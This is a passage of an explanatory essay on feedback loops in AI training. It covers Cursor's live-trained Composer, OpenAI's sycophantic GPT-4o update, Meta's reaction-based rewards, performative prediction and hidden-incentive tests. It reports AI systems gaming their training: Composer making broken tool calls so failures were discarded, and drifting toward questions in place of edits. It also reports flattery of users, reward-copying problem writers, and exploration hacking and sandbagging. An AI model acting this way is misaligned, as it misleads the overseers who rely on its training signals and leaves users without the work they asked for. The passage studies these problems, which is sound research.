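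1. The current version works for users, producing billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm updates all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that it has not become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

This takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Cursor A/B tested versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no baseline rates or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much the first two changes matter.

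### The broken tool calls

Composer acts by making tool calls, which are structured instructions for actions such as reading a file. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this kept those examples out of its training data, so they never received a negative reward.

Ordinary policy-gradient updates could produce this trick without Composer planning it, though Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick. The explanation that follows is an inference, since Cursor has not published the details of its update.

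As an earlier section showed, when a model samples action a with advantage A, the score of every action b changes in proportion to A(**1**[b = a] − π(b)). If the pipeline discards every example of an action u, its score can change only through the other actions. On average, the change is proportional to

$$-\pi(u)\sum_{a \neq u}\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

When the other actions do badly on average, the sum is negative, so the score of u goes up. Penalising the real attempts lowers their probability, and since all the probabilities add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, which is higher than the negative advantage of a failed attempt.

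Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and the average reward over all tasks is about 0, so each attempt's advantage is roughly its reward. Composer makes a real attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. The table shows the average change in the broken call's score from one update:

| Treatment of broken calls | Hard task (20% of real attempts succeed) | Easy task (90% succeed) |
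|---|---|---|
| Discarded | +0.012 | −0.016 |
| Scored −1 | −0.008 | −0.035 |

If Cursor discards broken calls, about 50 updates of this size would raise the share of calls that are broken from 2% to 50% on hard tasks and lower it on easy tasks. This only requires the weights to respond differently to hard and easy tasks, although the result looks like deliberate evasion.

If the algorithm compared each attempt only with other real attempts at the same task, the attempts' advantages would average zero and would not push the model towards broken calls. But a user usually sees only one attempt at each request, so live training may have to use a baseline that covers many tasks. Most real attempts at hard tasks then score below that baseline and get negative advantages.

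Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as negative examples, as in the second row of the table. Filtering out malformed data is usually harmless when the data come from elsewhere, but here the model could produce malformed data itself.

### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This fault was harder to recognise because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. But according to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction.

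They do not describe the quirk. A reward that only deducts points for bad edits would have this effect. Even an edit with a 95% chance of success would then have a slightly negative average reward, while a question would always score zero. Tab also gives zero for doing nothing, but its accepted suggestions earn points. A programmer who sees no Tab suggestion can also keep typing, whereas a Composer user is still waiting for the work they requested.

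Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and adjusted the reward until the rate stabilised. The problem was in how the reward compared questions with edits, so restoring discarded data would not have helped.

### How far users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from collecting data to calculating rewards can have a flaw. But they argue that real users also make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but users who need working code will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes a "bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

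This argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition they state themselves. The users who got broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance could not affect the reward. Users also cannot object to faults they do not notice. An edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the codebase for months and look like a success.

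Users can even prefer the worse behaviour, at least for a while. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can rate agreeable answers more highly, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also contributed.

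OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Its account does not include a training run without the ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had just been added to the reward. A model trained to earn better ratings would be expected to do well in the test, whether or not its answers were good for people.

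OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Wider use helped expose the problem, as Cursor's argument would predict, but only after the update had reached everyone. OpenAI said it would treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

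### Other products that learn from their users

Few companies describe loops as fast as Cursor's. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. OpenAI's loop was similarly slow, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

Meta has trained models on heart-emoji reactions, which users of its Meta AI chatbot give to about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these "Love Reactions". They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love Reactions, changing only the weight on the last. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 increased Love Reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of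 0.3 by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at the higher one.

Too much weight on the prediction also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use the heart reaction to end a conversation warmly. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

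Before this training, the reward model had predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love Reactions. But none of those versions had been trained directly to increase the reactions, and a score can become less reliable once a model trains on it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of chatbots that Meta improved with live user traffic. A reward model trained on that traffic gave the twelfth version the higher score more than 70% of the time, but users' engagement fell. The researchers concluded that this version had overfitted to the traffic used to train the reward model, and they treated the disagreement between this reward model and another one as a warning.

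xAI's approach is less clear. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, Elon Musk announced in February 2026 that Grok would improve every week based on use and feedback. That could mean new weights, new instructions or other changes to the product. Simulated practice also remains important at Cursor, which credits its later Composer 2.5 partly to more complex training environments.

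### Whether retraining settles down

If people change their behaviour in response to every new version, retraining may never produce a model that fits how they behave once it is in use. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions under which it will. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a company deploys a model with weights θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. Retraining picks the weights that would have done best on the data the last model produced:

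$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

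Convergence depends on three numbers:

- **ε** measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' weights are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one into the other.
- **β** limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the data or the weights change.
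- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss. With more curvature, a change in the data moves the best weights less.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

Suppose a video site predicts that people will watch a certain video for θ minutes, and it promotes videos with high predictions. The actual average is 10 + εθ minutes. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Each round sets the new prediction to the latest average:

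$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 6.25 |
| Long run | 20 | Grows without limit | 6.67 |

With ε = 0.5, the distance from 20 halves every round. With ε = 1.2, raising the prediction raises the average by even more, so the prediction never catches up. A real video's watch time can't grow forever, so the formula would eventually stop applying. In the last column, a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another road.

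### Stable models can be bad ones

In the video example, the stable prediction is also optimal, but in general the two differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable model predicts 76.7%, which is then the true chance. The optimal model predicts 90%, although the true chance is then only 80%. The higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Retraining does not find this solution because it does not account for the prediction's effect on the data. The next section covers when learning algorithms do reward behaviour that changes the data.

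Stability, like ordinary regret, compares alternatives on data that the current policy has already influenced, so it can mislead in the same way. If the news site in an earlier section already ran sensational stories, retraining on recent clicks would keep it running them, even though it would have got twice as many clicks by running careful stories all along.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if people respond weakly and the loss does not depend too strongly on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that without the second condition, the only stable model can have the highest loss of any model. For example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the data are z = 0.9θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − z². Retraining treats z as fixed, so it always chooses θ = 0, which gives a loss of 0. Choosing θ = 1 or θ = −1 would change the data enough to lower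 the loss to −0.31.

### When people respond strongly

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when εβ/γ is only slightly above the threshold of 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player would gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly, although a problem with a single weight, like the video example, remains easy.

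A penalty on large predictions can bring retraining back under control, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may also eliminate the useful solutions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a case in which the penalty preserves what matters. He assumes that each outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality, which he calls the stable signal. In the video example, this is the 10. Adding δθ² to the squared error changes the update to

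$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}$$

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the prediction now converges to 33.3. The actual average is then 50 minutes, so the prediction is stable but much too low. The prediction for a video with a stable signal of 20 would converge to 66.7, so the predictions still rank the two videos correctly. The ranking can fail if people respond more strongly to predictions about some videos than others. With the same penalty, the prediction for a video with a signal of 12 and an ε of 0.5 would converge to only 12, below the 33.3 for the video with a signal of 10.

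Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure ε in this model. In the first column of the table, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so ε is 5/10, or 0.5. The site can then calculate the stable prediction, 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, and use it immediately. This shortcut fails if people's responses change from round to round.

Sometimes no single stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In an extreme version, students graduate if and only if they get help, and they get help if their predicted chance is 50% or less. A model retrained on only the latest results would alternate forever between predicting 0% and 100%, and it would be wrong every time.

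If the school instead retrains on all the results so far, its predictions go 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, settling near 1/2. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this. If an algorithm's average regret falls to zero, choosing at random among the models it has produced approaches stability, however people respond. This means that no single alternative model would have done noticeably better on the data those models generated. But the standard algorithms with such regret guarantees need a convex loss, which large neural networks do not have, so the result does not directly cover Composer or ChatGPT.

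Stability also doesn't measure whether the predictions help anyone. In the extreme version of the school example, every student would graduate if the model always predicted failure, even though all its predictions would be wrong.

### When only some outcomes are recorded

The results so far assume that the company sees every outcome, but lenders find out whether applicants repay only if they accept them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on the accepted cases alone can end as far as possible from the right model, even if people do not react to the model.

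In their example, 10% of people have the feature x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. Suppose these people are loan applicants, and all of them would repay. The model predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is between 0 and some maximum, so raising the prediction for one group lowers it for the other. If the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best choice is θ = 0, which predicts 50% for both groups. But a lender that starts with any positive θ and accepts only applicants with a predicted chance of at least 50% lends only to the first group. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes moves θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying.

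Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data. The lender estimates a range for each applicant's chance of repayment, and the model trains on a loss that allows for the worst case within that range. The error is small if the lender rejects few people or can estimate narrow ranges. In simulated lending, this method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. Cursor's broken tool calls were an easier problem, because Cursor could see that they had failed and give them a definite penalty.

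## Testing whether learning rewards behaviour that changes the data

Composer's broken tool calls kept its failures out of the training data, but that alone does not show why it made them. A system can change its data by accident. Learning can also favour a behaviour because of how it changes the data, and in principle a system could intend the change. Each explanation needs different evidence:

| Explanation | Why the behaviour occurs | Evidence needed |
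|---|---|---|
| Accident | For reasons unrelated to its effect on the data | The data change when someone changes the behaviour |
| Selection | Its effect on the data improved the learner's score, so learning made it more common | It becomes less common when the learner no longer benefits from that effect |
| Intent | The system expects the effect and acts to bring it about | The system knows it is in training, prefers one result to another, and acts consistently on that preference |

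Suppose 30% of a speech assistant's users are non-native speakers. Version A understands 95% of requests from native speakers and 80% from non-native speakers, or 90.5% overall. Version B does equally well with native speakers but understands only 60% of requests from non-native speakers. Most of them leave, and once they make up only 5% of its users, B understands about 93% of requests overall. B's effect on its users is an accident if the company never compares the two versions. But if the company tries each version for a few months and keeps the one with the higher overall percentage, it selects B because B drove people away, and this requires no intent in either version.

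### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied selection by distinguishing three properties of an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. They call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed.

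Some readers' clicks may be easier to predict than others'. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks would then have an incentive to drive away the less predictable readers, because its accuracy would rise. This incentive may stay hidden if the algorithm learns only from the accuracy of each prediction. Adding a process that selects recommenders by their later accuracy could reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not learn to drive readers away, because working out which articles do so may be too hard.

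Good behaviour does not prove that the incentive is absent, because a change to the learning algorithm can bring out a new behaviour even if the score stays the same. Hiding an incentive also does not rule out the behaviour, since a recommender with no incentive to change its readers may still change them by accident.

Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests" to find out which algorithms reveal incentives of this kind. These tests are environments so simple that a learner should have no trouble pursuing an incentive once it is revealed.

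### A game against one's past self

One unit test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single agent plays repeatedly against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

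Cooperating always costs half a point in the current round and adds a full point in the next. If an agent cooperates with probability p in every round, then

$$\text{average reward} = p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

The first p is the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round, and −p/2 is the penalty for cooperating now. Always cooperating gives a reward of 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting.

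In this test, however, cooperation counts as failure. The designers want a short-sighted learner, one that credits each move only with that round's reward, because it has no incentive to change its future circumstances. It should respond only to the −p/2 and defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its later situation, much as the recommender might do to make its audience more predictable.

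Plain policy-gradient learners that gave no weight to future rewards almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same and each learner still gave no weight to future rewards, but learners in large populations often failed. Shorter intervals between replacements also made failure more common.

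For example, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns an average reward of −0.05, while one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45, so the outer loop tends to replace the second with a copy of the first. This selection between learners favours cooperation, even though each learner's own updates push it towards defection.

The same problem appeared in a second unit test, which used a prediction task. The model predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so its best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round and so easy to predict. Guessing 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to that guess's expected squared error, which the model can make up for only in later rounds. Models trained in the ordinary way passed this test too, but population-based training often led to failure.

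### Two mechanisms

One mechanism is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than their own updates do. Krueger and colleagues isolated this mechanism by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy gradient on the total reward over several rounds. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the outer loop included reward from more than one round.

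This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training also caused failures when it replaced learners after every round. The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's present move and its previous one. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it probably earns the higher reward that follows cooperation. The algorithm can then credit the present move with a benefit that the previous move produced.

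Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, until one defects and earns 0.5. The outer loop copies the defector over one of the other agents. In the next round, the new defector earns 0.5 because the previous move in its game was to cooperate, but the original defector earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies one defector over the other. In the following round, both defectors earn −0.5 because the previous move in each of their games was to defect. The cooperators still earn 0, which is now the best score, so the outer loop starts copying them over the defectors, and defection dies out.

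Q-learning can show this mechanism without an outer loop. In this test, the agent tracked the average reward for each move and gave no weight to future rewards. It chose the move with the higher average 90% of the time and a random move otherwise. If its previous moves were evenly split between cooperation and defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent's own choices determine that split. While it is cooperating, most cooperative moves follow another cooperative move and earn 0. When it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 repeatedly, which lowers the average for defection until the agent switches back.

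In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time, and the averages for both moves stayed near −0.07. An average of −0.07 for cooperation means that 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection. The same average for defection means that 43% of defections followed a cooperative move. The agent must switch in each direction equally often, so it makes 43 cooperative moves for every 7 defections. It therefore cooperates 86% of the time, which is within the observed range.

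However, only 10 of the full set of 30 runs failed. In all 10, the agent had to start with a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and in the favourable situation that follows cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. Short-sighted Q-learning can therefore reveal the incentive, but the experiment is not evidence that it often will.

### Swapping environments

If an agent cooperates because it benefits in the next round, giving that benefit to another agent should remove the incentive. Krueger and colleagues did this with context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each round, so a learner's action affected whichever learner used that copy next.

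Suppose the learners in the population cooperate half the time on average. A learner that cooperates with probability p then earns about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}p$$

The learner that cooperates 90% of the time now averages −0.45, and the one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.05. These scores are the reverse of their earlier ones, so the outer loop copies the defector.

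Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen in plain learners, and no Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and replacement after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

These results are also good evidence of selection. Swapping leaves the reward table unchanged and removes only the learner's share of the later benefit, so if the agents had been cooperating for some unrelated reason, they should have kept cooperating.

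### A simulated news recommender

The same researchers built a toy model of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click and chose one to put at the top. Readers became more interested in the topic of the top article, and types of reader who liked what they saw came back more often. Some auto-induced distribution shift was therefore guaranteed, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase it.

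Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained using population-based training, which selected them for accuracy. They repeated the comparison 20 times. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

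More accurate recommenders might change their readers more for some other reason, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those under population-based training caused more change than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. The results also depended on the simulation's settings, including that the mix of readers changed faster than the readers' interests.

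Context swapping did not work here. It had no clear effect on the changes in readers under population-based training, and it made learning harder for the separately trained recommenders. This was probably because the copies of the news service had diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience then had to predict the clicks of another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same rewards apply in every copy.

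Population-based training increased the shift, but the experiment meant to remove the benefit of changing the audience also disrupted learning, so the evidence for selection is weaker than in the unit tests.

People can act as the outer loop too. A company might train each recommender only on immediate clicks, then keep whichever version has the most active users after three months. That choice rewards long-term effects on users, including those the training algorithm did not account for. A test for hidden incentives therefore has to cover how people choose between versions as well as the training code.

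### Learning what to aim for while acting

In the unit tests, the rule for scoring behaviour never changes. Some systems also learn the rule, for instance from people's answers about what they want. Such a system can raise its score by influencing those answers.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is easier, so the child earns 10 points if the goal is banking and 1 point if it is medicine. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say:

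| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | It makes no difference, because both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each names either career with equal probability, regardless of the other | It can change the goal, but the chance of "banker" is 50% either way | Unriggable but influenceable |
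| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this | It determines the goal | Riggable |

An uninfluenceable process learns a fact about the world that the agent's actions cannot change. Let $P(R \mid \mu)$ be the probability that R is the right reward function if the world is μ. After the agent has had experience h, the process must give R the probability

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

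The agent's experience can change its beliefs about which world it is in, but its actions do not affect $P(R \mid \mu)$. Unriggability is a weaker condition that requires only that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

In the riggable case, the child may choose an action that is worse under both goals. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point. The child asks her anyway, because doing so leads to a banking goal worth 9 points after the penalty, while asking the father leads to a medical goal worth 1. But asking the father would have earned 10 instead of 9 judged by the banking goal alone, and 1 instead of 0 judged by the medical goal alone.

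Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this if it maximises its expected reward. However, unriggability does not prevent all manipulation. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because white and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

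They also trained agents by Q-learning in a small grid, where an agent could ask a parent which goal to pursue and then collect either money or a stethoscope. The agent lost 0.1 points per step, and the mother's answer counted as the correct goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided between the two goals and took the money, for an apparent score of 4.9. Its score by the correct goal was −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. When each parent's answer was random, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. Its apparent score was 5.2, but its score by the correct goal was only 2.45 because the parents disagreed half the time.

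Their remedy is to define the goal as what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother and ask her. The agent could still ask the father, but his answer now affected its goal only if it was evidence of what the mother would have said. The designers must specify the default, and what counts as asking, in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

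A policy that writes the answers people compare is in a similar position to the child. If an answer led the reward model to learn an easier standard, the policy's later scores would rise. An update that credits each answer only with its current score doesn't directly reward this effect, but an outer loop that keeps the policies with the best scores after several rounds could.

### Rewarding a model for useful training data

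Some researchers reward a model's effect on its own training on purpose. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAL, in which a model learns to write data that will improve it. They call the model's output a "self-edit". It can contain training text, and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Training has two loops:

$$\theta' = \text{fine-tune}(\theta, e), \qquad r = \text{score of } \theta' \text{ on the task}$$

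In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, and a copy of the model trains on that self-edit. The outer loop tests the copy and trains the original model to write more self-edits like those that led to good test results. The reward therefore measures how a self-edit affects a model that trains on it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it measures the quality of the answer itself.

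This makes data go out of date in a new way, because the value of a self-edit depends on the weights it will change. A text that helped an earlier version of the model may do nothing for the current one, so Zweiger and colleagues generated and scored self-edits with the current model. They found PPO and GRPO unstable, so they used a simpler method that imitates successful self-edits and ignores the rest.

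In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote implications of a passage, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
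| The passage and the model's implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Having the model write implications produced nearly half of the improvement over training on the passage with single passages, and about three-quarters with 200 passages together. Rewarding useful implications added another 7.3 percentage points with single passages and 2.8 with 200.

The other experiment used visual puzzles from a test called ARC. A 1-billion-parameter model chose how to transform the example puzzles and which training settings to use. Its self-edits led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. But the evaluation used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and a fixed configuration designed by people solved all eight.

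SEAL is also slow, because scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the edits ran one at a time. When the model made a series of permanent updates, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

### SEAL's successors

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this forgetting with a method called SCoL. The model chooses which of its own layers to update for each new passage. It is rewarded for learning the passage and penalised for forgetting earlier ones. After 100 passages, SCoL answered 20.5% of questions about the earlier passages correctly, compared with 1.3% for SEAL applied in the same way.

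However, the original model scored 28.2% without learning any of the passages, so SCoL did worse after 100 updates than the model did with none. A fixed rule that always updated the last ten layers retained almost as much as SCoL, at 20.1%. Choosing the layers for each passage helped more with immediate learning, where SCoL scored 35.4% and the fixed rule 28.8%.

Each update in SCoL changes the model that will choose the next one. The stated goal is to maximise total reward over the series of updates, but training compares the choices for each passage only by their scores at that point. A choice therefore gets no direct credit for making later passages easier to learn. How far ahead a method counts rewards limits which effects on the data it can select for, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

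Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let a model write both its self-edits and the instructions for producing them. Accuracy was 45.1% with its best instructions and 50.3% with the best human-written ones. The model soon began proposing very similar instructions, much as behaviour narrows in ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, SOAR, in which one copy of a model acts as a teacher and another as a student. The teacher writes mathematics problems with answers, and the student trains on them for ten updates. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a separate set of hard problems, which the teacher never sees. The original model had failed all 128 attempts at each of those problems.

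Students that trained directly on hard problems solved 9.6% of the test problems from one benchmark within 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's problems to their training raised this by 9.3 percentage points, although only about a third of those problems had fully correct solutions. Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a reward that took less compute, given for moderately difficult problems. One of three such teachers wrote problems that helped students little or not at all, and as a group these teachers wrote much less varied problems than the original model did.

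Measuring a student's improvement requires training it again and again. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates how useful a problem will be from gradients. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on the new problem's solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on a reference solution. One small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the reference loss by about

$$\eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

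A large gradient can make this product large even if its direction is only roughly right. The problem-writer's reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their sizes.

In one experiment, the writer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. The writer learned to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the problems eligible for the reward were close copies, often with only the names changed. A copy has nearly the same gradient as the original, so it scores well even though it teaches the solver little.

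Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut copying to below 0.5%. With this change, the method solved as many theorems as one using a difficulty-based reward, in 40% less computing time, though each method was run only once. Even a reward meant to produce useful training data can therefore favour data that score well without being useful.

### What intent would require

None of these methods requires the model to understand training. Selection can favour a self-edit, a copied theorem or a cooperative move because of its results, whether or not the model predicts them. Saying that the model intends those results is a stronger claim, and researchers discuss two forms of intent.

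In exploration hacking, a model strategically changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence what it learns. In gradient hacking, a model tries to influence how the updates change its weights. In the terms used earlier, exploration hacking works through the sampling effect, while gradient hacking aims at the optimisation effect.

Exploration hacking is possible in principle because training directly reinforces only what the model samples, and equally bad attempts in a group each get zero advantage. Reward hacking is different because a model can earn a high score in an unintended way without planning to affect training. Exploration hacking also differs from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, because an exploration hacker might perform well on purpose to protect a habit it already has.

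A finding of intent would require three things:

- **Knowledge of being trained.** The model must connect its present actions with later changes to itself. General knowledge of how reinforcement learning works is not enough if the model does not apply it to its own situation.
- **A preference about the result.** The model must favour one outcome of training over another. If it avoids an action whatever it believes training would do, the avoidance may be only a habit.
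- **Consistent action.** The model must act on that preference across many attempts, because training can reinforce occasional lapses.

Suppose a coding model never uses a testing tool during training. The cause may be accidental, such as an early network failure that led the model to stop using the tool. But if the training pipeline discards attempts that don't use the tool, while attempts that do often fail and are penalised, learning may have favoured avoiding it. Restoring the discarded attempts with suitable scores would test this. Intent would be more plausible if the model used the tool whenever it believed that nobody would train on the result, and if its behaviour changed with what it believed training would do. A log of the missing attempts can't establish intent, because they look the same in all three cases.

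In 2026, researchers found that models built to resist reinforcement-learning training could resist some of it. This makes exploration hacking a real possibility, but it is not evidence that models do it without being built to.

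## Measuring the effect and choosing a remedy

A team working on a feedback loop needs to know how strongly the system's behaviour affects what it learns, and where in the loop the harm arises. The team can do this work without settling what the model intends.

### Removing a record and training again

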